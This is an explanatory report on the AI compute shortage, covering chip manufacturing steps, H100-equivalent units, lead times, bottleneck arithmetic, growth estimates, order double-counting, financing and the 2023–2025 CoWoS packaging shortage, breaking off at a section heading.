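# The AI compute shortage: demand growing about threefold a year, past workarounds to chip bottlenecks, and the EUV limit

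## How an AI chip is made and how computing supply is counted

AI accelerators are chips designed to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI systems. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The total computing power of these chips, usually called compute, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Buyers still want more than chipmakers can supply.

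Shortages of chip packaging, electric power, memory and advanced wafers have each appeared to limit that growth, and the industry has at least partly worked around each one. The next limit may be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, acknowledged that the company's supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, as Sterling and Vifflin reported in *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Whether the industry can work around this limit too depends on how the supply chain fits together and how long each part takes to grow.

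### From order to data centre

Work on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, a current model, that ships in the last week of December starts years earlier, with the design. Nvidia does this itself, using specialised software. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for that software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of concentration along the AI supply chain. AMD, Amazon, Google and Huawei design accelerators too. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

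Most of these companies own no chip factories, or fabs. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, which for AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei relies on a separate supply chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Customers have to reserve capacity well in advance. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that Nvidia had committed early to orders it could not cancel (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). By his account, when Google came back for more TPU capacity, TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong.

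TSMC first makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It builds many identical dies at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts them apart. The process node (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm) is the generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. Epoch AI places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, so the dies in the December accelerator date from early September.

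TSMC gets high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, from other companies. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. The stack sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all HBM. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

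About eight weeks before shipment, at the start of November in this example, TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks on one base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC also does roughly 90 percent of this work, by Akimitsu's figures. Packaging needs both parts, so if the memory arrives late, finished logic dies have to wait.

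Contract manufacturers, including Taiwan's Foxconn, one of the largest, mount the accelerators TSMC ships on circuit boards and build them into servers and racks with ordinary processors and networking gear. The supply of circuit boards matters too. Patel says that when TSMC was weighing Nvidia's requests for more chips, it checked with board makers that they had enough capacity. The Chinese firm Victory Giant is one of Nvidia's largest board suppliers. Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), an investor newsletter and so a weaker source, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, met Foxconn and TSMC on one trip in October 2026 to line up processors, packaging and memory together. It adds that AMD now plans three to five years ahead with such partners, up from one or two.

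The last step is installing the chips in a building with enough power and cooling, which can happen well after delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its estimates include some that are not yet installed.

### Printing a chip with light

Lithography, which prints the pattern of each layer of a chip, is the manufacturing step that matters most for the EUV limit. Chipmakers coat the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and put it into a machine that projects light through a mask, a kind of stencil carrying the layer's pattern. The mask is four times larger than the pattern it prints, according to a profile of ASML by Brainport Eindhoven, the organisation for the company's home region. The machine's optics shrink the image onto a small patch of the wafer, the wafer shifts, and the machine prints the next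 patch until it has covered the wafer (ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the same sequence). One pass of one wafer through the machine is called an exposure. Other equipment then etches material away or deposits more, and the cycle repeats. A chip needs dozens of these cycles because its circuits are three-dimensional. A layer of parallel wires sits above the transistors, followed by a layer of holes that carry connections upward, then more wires running crosswise, and each of these layers needs its own mask. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, of which 20 use EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which mostly use 193 nm light, print the coarser layers. Brainport Eindhoven gives a higher total of 100 or more repeats for an entire chip.

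### Units

Fabs and packaging plants measure capacity in wafers per month. A capacity figure needs to specify the kind of wafer, since logic, DRAM and packaging wafers are different products. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025. It also estimates that chips made worldwide that year at 5 nm and below used 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, or about 280,000 a month.

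AI chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI measures supply in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by counting chips. The unit is based on the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A chip's H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds of one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 totaled 2 million H100e, an average of 2.5 each.

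H100e is based on a chip's rated peak speed, but real work also depends on how fast memory delivers data and how fast chips exchange it. Epoch AI has built a second index that takes both into account. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in peak 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best common unit available, but it can miss a good part of what a new generation of chips adds.

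The other common measure is the gigawatt of AI capacity, meaning the number of chips whose data centres draw one gigawatt of electricity. A current chip such as the Blackwell draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of overheads in the servers and the building. At about 2,000 watts per chip, a gigawatt corresponds to about 500,000 chips. If each is worth 2.5 H100e, like Broadcom's recent TPUs, that makes 1.25 million H100e. The worldwide total gives a similar ratio. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put it in January 2026 at over 15 million H100e, needing over 10 gigawatts. For Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, Patel puts a gigawatt at about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

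The Decoder's figure of 15 million is for the installed stock, which is all the compute in service at a given time, while yearly additions are the compute that arrives in one year. Strictly, the installed stock here is all the compute chipmakers have delivered, since Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. This matters little while growth is this fast, because chips less than two years old make up eight ninths of a stock that triples every year.

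Confusing the stock of compute with the yearly additions to it leads to bad forecasts, because a ceiling on chip production sharply slows the stock's growth without stopping it. Suppose the stock triples from 1 to 3 in a year, an addition of 2. If chip output then hits a ceiling and additions stay at 2 a year, the stock still rises to 5 and then 7, but its growth rate drops from 200 percent to 67 percent and then 40 percent.

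### Lead times

Lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity to its first output. A 2025 Epoch AI essay compared lead times across the chain. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping up its output takes another one to two. The evidence for packaging is only indirect. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity more than doubled during 2024 and nearly doubled again during 2025, which is consistent with a lead time of about a year, though some of that growth must come from earlier decisions.

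| What someone adds | Typical lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| A packaging line | about 1 year | inferred from CoWoS growth |
| New equipment in an existing fab | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| A new leading-edge fab | 3–5 years | TSMC; Epoch AI gives 4–5 |
| A lithography machine from ASML's planned output | 12–18 months | Epoch AI |
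| More capacity to build EUV machines | first new phase not before 2029 | Sterling and Vifflin |

Times within a row can vary widely. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Patel has seen Amazon finish one in eight months, whereas Epoch AI expected Meta's much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years. Fab timelines are harder to shorten. Wei told analysts several times in one call that there were no shortcuts, and in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) he said a wholly new process node takes five to seven years from development to volume production.

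The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. A chipmaker with a place in ASML's queue can get a machine in about a year, but ASML needs much longer to increase the number of machines it builds, because it has to expand its own factories first. This may be why TSMC could say in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, three months before Fouquet acknowledged a shortfall. TSMC was describing its own plans, which it had worked out with its suppliers well in advance. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are booking machines from the same limited supply.

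### Bottlenecks and workarounds

A bottleneck is the step that limits the output of the whole chain, so that extra capacity anywhere else yields no extra chips. In symbols, if step $i$ has capacity $c_i$ per year and a gigawatt of chips uses up $u_i$ of it, yearly output in gigawatts is

$$Q = \min_i \frac{c_i}{u_i}.$$

Suppose chipmakers could devote 550,000 wafers of 3 nm logic and 1.19 million wafers of DRAM to Rubin chips in a year. By Patel's figures, that is enough logic for 10 gigawatts but enough memory for only 7, so they would make 7. A new 3 nm fab would not raise output, while doubling the DRAM would raise it only to 10 gigawatts, where logic would become the bottleneck.

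Unequal lead times keep this process going. If demand for compute triples every year and chips get about 1.6 times faster each year, which is Epoch AI's long-run average, the number of chips has to rise about 1.9-fold a year. Someone planning a data centre one year ahead has to foresee slightly less than a doubling, while someone planning a fab four years ahead has to foresee a twelvefold increase and pay for the capacity before any of that increase arrives. Few suppliers will take that risk. According to Patel, each firm down the supply chain builds for somewhat less than its customers ask, so the shortfall grows along the chain.

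The steps with the longest lead times have still not been the first to limit supply. Patel says this is because packaging and AI data centres started from a small base, while logic and memory fabs already had huge capacity serving phones and PCs and could shift it to AI. Packaging ran short early but, being relatively simple, caught up within a couple of years. Power and data centres ran short next. Once the fabs have no spare capacity left, supply can grow only through new construction, and the step that is slowest to build becomes the bottleneck. Patel expects the bottleneck to reach ASML by 2028 or 2029.

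A workaround is any change that raises output above the limit a bottleneck seemed to set. It can be partial and usually has a drawback. The most obvious workaround is to build more capacity. TSMC is adding 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, due to start volume production between early 2027 and 2028. This category also includes getting more output from existing equipment, such as through ASML's planned upgrades to machines already in the field. Building more has no natural limit, but it takes the full lead time.

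Reallocation moves existing capacity from other products to AI chips, which is quicker than building a new factory. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production and closing two old fabs for smaller wafers to free their space. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, phone chips fell from 26 to 22 percent of its revenue, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose from 61 to 66 percent. How much capacity is left to move is disputed. TSMC still seems to have some logic capacity to move, since it earns about a fifth of its revenue from phones, but Patel says phones and PCs have no more to give. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers, compared with over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, though much capacity has shifted since then.

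Substitution means using a different input to do the same job. A data centre that cannot get a grid connection can run on its own gas turbines. A chip designer short of CoWoS can consider Intel's competing packaging technology, as some TSMC customers are doing. A chipmaker without EUV machines can use DUV ones and print each fine layer in several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, which is how Chinese firms make 7 nm chips today. The substitute is usually worse in some way. The turbines mostly just cost more, while the 7 nm chips perform worse, and Patel argues that the performance gap is much larger in real use than peak speeds suggest.

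## How fast demand and supply are growing

The commonly cited figure of threefold growth a year can refer to the installed stock of AI compute, the compute that chipmakers sell in a quarter, or the compute that a single AI company uses. These have grown at different rates, and by mid-2026 probably only the leading AI companies were still growing that fast.

### What the estimates measure

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it calculated that rate from quarterly sales. It estimated each designer's quarterly sales of each chip model, mainly from company revenue and analysts' reports, and converted them into H100 equivalents. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals. The slope gives growth of 3.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months.

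That interval reflects how far the quarterly figures scatter around the trend line, but not errors in the sales estimates. Epoch AI says the intervals for those estimates mostly extend to about 1.5 times either side of the central figure. An error that inflates every quarter by the same proportion doesn't change the slope, so the growth rate is more certain than the totals. Missing data may make the line a little too steep, because the series includes Nvidia from 2022 and Google from the end of that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI says these three accounted for less than 10% of the compute in early 2024, but its own entries for that quarter add up to about 25%.

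A single growth rate for the whole period also hides a surge in 2023. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and about 422,000 in the same quarter a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In October 2026 Epoch AI therefore estimated growth in 2023 separately. The compute that chipmakers sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months rather than the seven implied by the single rate. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips, puts growth in their total computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019, so the pace since 2024 looks ordinary and 2023 looks like the exception.

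It is unclear whether growth has slowed further. Growth was lower in the latest quarters, but the change isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026. A single quarter can also overstate growth. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in H100e, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because it shipped 65 percent more chips and the chips were faster. But Epoch AI's January data put TPU shipments at about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2 million shipped a year later is again 2.5-fold growth.

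### Why the stock's growth slows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of compute by the end of 2025. The Decoder's January figure of 15 million was probably lower because the data then stopped around the end of October for Nvidia and Google. The total stock tripled during 2025, while the compute added that year was only 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge, because sales are then large relative to the existing stock.

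Let $G$ be the factor by which the stock grows in one year and $g$ the factor by which yearly additions grow. Each year's stock is the old stock plus the additions, and it follows that the next year's factor, $G'$, is

$$G' = 1 + g\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad G' - g = \frac{G - g}{G}.$$

So the gap between the two growth rates shrinks every year, and it shrinks more when the stock is growing faster. With $G = 3$ and $g = 2.5$, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after one year and 0.06 after two. The table starts from Epoch AI's 2025 figures and assumes that additions then grow 2.5-fold a year.

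| Year | Added in the year (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock | Stock if it kept tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× | 20 |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 60 |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× | 180 |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× | 540 |

This calculation assumes that chipmakers can keep multiplying their output by 2.5, so it is not a forecast. Even under that assumption, the stock at the end of 2028 is more than a third smaller than it would be if it kept tripling. In the newest measurement, from Epoch AI, peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so growth of the stock in H100e has probably already dropped below threefold.

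*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's figures, puts the past year's growth in the total capacity of AI chips at 4.6-fold on the index for agents, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. According to the report, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 brought 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Since that is less than 4.6, growth in total capacity should slow on this index too. Much of the recent jump came from one change of chip generation. By Epoch AI's model, replacing an Nvidia H200 with a GB300, a late Blackwell chip, multiplies the capacity of one GPU by eight, while moving from the GB300 to Rubin multiplies it by about 2.2. The index measures potential capacity, and when Epoch AI checked it against the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the calculated speed.

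Some of the chips that chipmakers have sold are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in service if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. A constant delay reduces the amount of compute in service but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, though a slowdown in sales takes longer to affect it.

Forecasts can also go wrong by starting from the wrong date. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and that the number would double every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million is probably Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, which counts H100 equivalents rather than chips. Doubling every nine months from that date gives about 320 million H100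 equivalents by the end of 2028, close to the figure in the table.

### More money and better chips

Compute grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in capital spending by hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, at about 70 percent a year. It put the long-run improvement in chips at about 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. Together these give

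$$1.7 \times 1.3 \approx 2.2,$$

which is well short of threefold and somewhat short of 2.5.

Part of the shortfall disappears when growth in spending is compared with growth in the chips added each year instead of the total stock. A year's spending buys that year's chips, and the stock's tripling in 2025 still partly reflected growth in 2023. A newer estimate of chip improvement explains most of the rest. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar had risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Combined with 1.7-fold growth in spending, that gives 2.5-fold growth ($1.7 \times 1.49$) in the computing power added each year. On those figures, higher spending accounts for a little under three fifths of the growth, measured in logarithms, and better value for money for the rest.

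The match is slightly closer than it should be, because neither factor measures exactly what the calculation needs. The 49 percent is based on an average over the chips companies bought each quarter, in constant dollars, so it can rise without any chip improving if buyers switch to chips that offer more speed per dollar. In the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much rated speed as a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is accounting, since Epoch AI prices a TPU at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for about 5 percent of the quarter's spending and about 11 percent of its compute. As TPU sales grow, this shift will have a larger effect on the average.

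The 70 percent is also only a stand-in for growth in spending on chips, because capital budgets pay for land, buildings and power connections too, some of them for future years. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) makes the same caveat about the hyperscalers' 2026 total, which it puts at nearly $700 billion. Growth is lower over a longer period, with *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reporting that hyperscaler spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, an average of a little under 60 percent a year. Nvidia's AI sales give some support to the 70 percent figure, since their growth settled at about 70 percent a year after the 2023 spike, according to Epoch AI.

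The split matters if chip manufacturing hits a limit. Extra money buys more chips when factories can expand, but otherwise it mostly raises the price of the available chips, which also reduces performance per dollar.

### Why sales understate demand

In a shortage, sales figures reflect how many chips manufacturers can deliver. If buyers wanted five times as many chips as last year but factories could make only 2.5 times as many, sales would grow 2.5-fold. Measuring demand requires looking at prices, what buyers do to get around the queue, and how much they use the chips they get.

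Hourly GPU rental prices are the most direct evidence that demand for compute is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that these prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. The supply of compute was growing at well over 2x a year during that time, so demand must have grown even faster. The value of older chips is further evidence. An H100 should normally lose value as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If performance per dollar improves by 30 to 49 percent a year, the rent for a fixed amount of computing should fall to between 30 and 46 percent of its starting level in three years. Patel argued in March 2026, however, that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier.

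His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10 to $13 billion a year, or roughly $2.30 to $3 an hour for each Blackwell-class chip. Rents can rise because chips are scarce or because better AI models let customers earn more from the same chip. Both are signs of real demand, because customers who rent by the hour pay for chips they can use at once.

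OpenAI, the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in terms of power, had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. The world's stock grew about twelvefold over the same period, by the arithmetic behind the table above. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

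Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has grown even faster. Its annualised revenue, meaning the latest month or so scaled up to a year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that it had passed $47 billion by May. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

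In spring 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Both belong to xAI, which makes competing models. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. Renting from a rival on such terms suggests that Anthropic's usual suppliers, Amazon and Google, couldn't deliver enough compute soon enough. The two companies still used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so their growth alone doesn't show how much compute everyone else wants.

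Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure that wider demand in tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. To estimate supply, the researchers modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index. A chip's speed is limited by its calculations or by its memory, whichever is slower. The researchers corrected their model against 111 real test runs, which implied that chips reach about 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. By this estimate, the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's compute, could write 20 billion tokens a second when each request was short, but only 500 million when each request came with 128,000 tokens to read first, as requests from coding agents often do.

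The researchers estimated what demand would be if others caught up with the heaviest users they could find. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. About 47 percent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Demand could be eight times supply if requests were long, but supply would be at least five times demand if they were short.

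The gap between the growth rates of demand and supply is more worrying than their current levels. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the researchers estimate that supply for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year, so even if supply were five times demand, demand would catch up in about 18 months. With the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity from Epoch AI's later index, it would take about two years.

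The tenfold figure is weak evidence about compute, though. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind those tokens, and a summary on a search page may come from a small model that needs little computing. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. The study shows that demand at present prices could easily outgrow supply. When it does, prices will rise and some users will switch to smaller models, so a tenfold increase in the tokens people want at present prices won't lead to a tenfold increase in chip purchases.

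### Doubts about the order books

At an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that many chip suppliers were planning around the same few buyers. AI stocks were falling at the time, and Nvidia's had lost almost 29 percent in a month, according to Duprey (2026), *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI*. A Chinese financial news report, 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), gives Altman's explanation. There had long been essentially one supplier of AI chips, he said, which could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need and plan its wafers accordingly. Now several suppliers ask, and each assumes that OpenAI will buy everything it makes.

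Demand can be overcounted without anyone being dishonest. Suppose OpenAI needs 10 gigawatts of chips in some future year and is in talks with three chip designers, each of which plans to sell it 6. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they add up to 18 gigawatts. This is double counting by sellers. Buyers can also double order at the same time, requesting extra chips from several suppliers because they expect to receive only part of each order, and planning to cancel whatever they don't need. Both problems get worse in a shortage and shrink quickly once it eases.

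Suppliers' order books are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because some of the same few customers are behind them. According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, AMD says demand exceeds supply and expects its revenue to grow more than 80 percent in 2027. Micron has contracts for over 75 percent of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year, and Coherent, which makes optical parts, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027. In August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, and AMD also counts OpenAI as a customer. The problem is smaller for logic dies because nearly all of these designers order from TSMC, which can see the total, although it can't tell how much of it the final buyers will use.

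Altman expects the need for compute to keep rising over the long term, with supply still behind demand in the short term, according to Fakti.bg. In a podcast interview the same autumn, he described a "very supply constrained environment" and called it "terrible" to leave scarce memory idle in personal computers, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. His warning about overbuilding is somewhat more credible because it goes against his interest as a buyer, since OpenAI's chips would get cheaper if chipmakers overbuilt.

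It is also unclear whether companies can finance continued growth of 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to sustain that growth. Smaller cloud companies are already under financial strain. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and the net debt of its competitor IREN grew from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 percent of the world's output, so another few years of 70 percent growth would require a larger share of the economy than anyone has tried to invest in AI.

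Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic argues that money is not the limit yet. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, and lenders have since put up nearly all of that sum. Investors led by Apollo funds committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion. Most of this lending depends on suppliers' guarantees. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support to the data centres' rent. Lenders asked for 8.5 percent interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support, against 5.75 percent on the largest supported part, though the unsupported debt would also be repaid last.

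The case study shows that credit is available and that suppliers are helping to pay for their own sales. If the labs' revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose both a customer and up to $29 billion. Parekh (2026), citing the news site The Information in the newsletter *AI*, puts the commitments that depend on that revenue at $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI.

OpenAI's revenue may have stopped growing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and the figure is still double the $25 billion that OpenAI passed in February, but it is no more than the company planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. A stall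 could mean that customers already have as much AI as they want, that they have moved to Anthropic, or that OpenAI lacks the chips to serve more of them. Only the first would mean lower demand for compute overall.

### Telling real demand from inflated orders

Signs of inflated orders should appear first in the rental market for installed chips. A company can order the same gigawatt from three suppliers, but it has little reason to rent three times the GPUs it can use this week. If hourly rents fell while order books stayed full, and old chips such as the H100 fell fastest, the orders would be suspect. The 30 percent rise dates from May 2026, so it is good evidence of a real shortage in the spring but little evidence about the autumn.

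Idle hardware would be another sign of hoarding. Buyers who hoard chips leave them in boxes or run them at low load, and the delay between delivery and first use grows. At CoreWeave, that delay shrank from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. A longer delay would not prove hoarding, though, because chips also sit unused when a building has no power.

The revenue of the companies at the end of the supply chain matters most for the years ahead, because it has to pay for everything upstream. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was about twice its rate of compute spending that quarter, while OpenAI's in November roughly equalled its compute budget for the year. Contract terms matter too, since a five-year lease or a non-cancellable order is a firmer commitment than a reservation. When lenders accept debt without a supplier's guarantee, it shows that they also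 believe in the demand, even though they have no chips to sell.

Most of these signs cover this quarter or the next few, but the factories that will make chips in 2028 and 2029 depend on decisions companies are making now. If Altman is right, suppliers' caution about building everything their customers ask for prevents a glut, and the EUV limit may arrive later than expected, but if the orders are real, the same caution makes the limit arrive sooner.

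## The packaging shortage of 2023 to 2025

The first bottleneck of the AI boom was advanced packaging, the step that joins finished logic dies to their memory. In 2023 TSMC could make enough logic dies for Nvidia's H100 but couldn't package them fast enough. Over the next two years it increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold, but in late 2026 customers still wanted more than it could deliver.

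### How CoWoS works

A logic die can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it. HBM narrows the gap by exchanging data over 1,024 lines per stack at once, compared with 64 for a module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers. A circuit board can't hold wiring that dense, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the logic die, on a base with much finer wires.

In the original form of CoWoS, that base is the interposer, a sheet of silicon about 100 micrometres thick that carries wiring but does no calculating. *AI Capacity Constraints*, a 2023 analysis by Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, describes the H100's package, in which the 814-square-millimetre logic die sits in the middle of the interposer with six smaller blocks around it. Five are HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and the sixth can be a blank piece of silicon that only supports the structure. Putting these chips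 on the interposer is the "chip on wafer" part of the name. TSMC then mounts the interposer on a package substrate, a larger board that connects to the server's circuit board. Fine wires in the interposer carry data between logic and memory, and vertical connections through it, called through-silicon vias, lead down to the substrate.

The interposer also has to be very large. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, called the reticle limit. The H100's logic die nearly fills that area, so an interposer that also holds memory has to span several such areas, which TSMC stitches together. The interposer for AMD's MI300 accelerator reached 3.5 times the limit in 2023. The industry measures packages in the same unit, so a "5x reticle" package is five times the limit.

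### Why packaging ran short first

Nvidia's quarterly H100 sales grew about thirteenfold during 2023. Logic wafers were easy to get because demand for phones and PCs was weak, and SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's 5 nm lines were running below 70 percent of capacity. Nvidia ordered far more logic wafers than it could use immediately, and TSMC stored them almost finished until it had room to package them.

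CoWoS had no such slack, because most of its output already went to AI chips and TSMC couldn't take capacity from other products. According to SemiAnalysis, AI orders had used up the spare capacity by the end of the first quarter of 2023. Nearly every data-centre accelerator with HBM also depended on TSMC's CoWoS. In April 2023 Wei said a customer had phoned within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in packaging.

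In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held in July, Wei said that TSMC had no trouble supplying wafers but couldn't meet all the demand for CoWoS. He said the company would double its CoWoS capacity in 2024, and he expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. In September the chairman, Mark Liu, said that TSMC was trying to meet about 80 percent of customers' needs. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023) quotes him calling the shortage "a temporary phenomenon" that should ease in a year and a half.

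### How fast TSMC expanded

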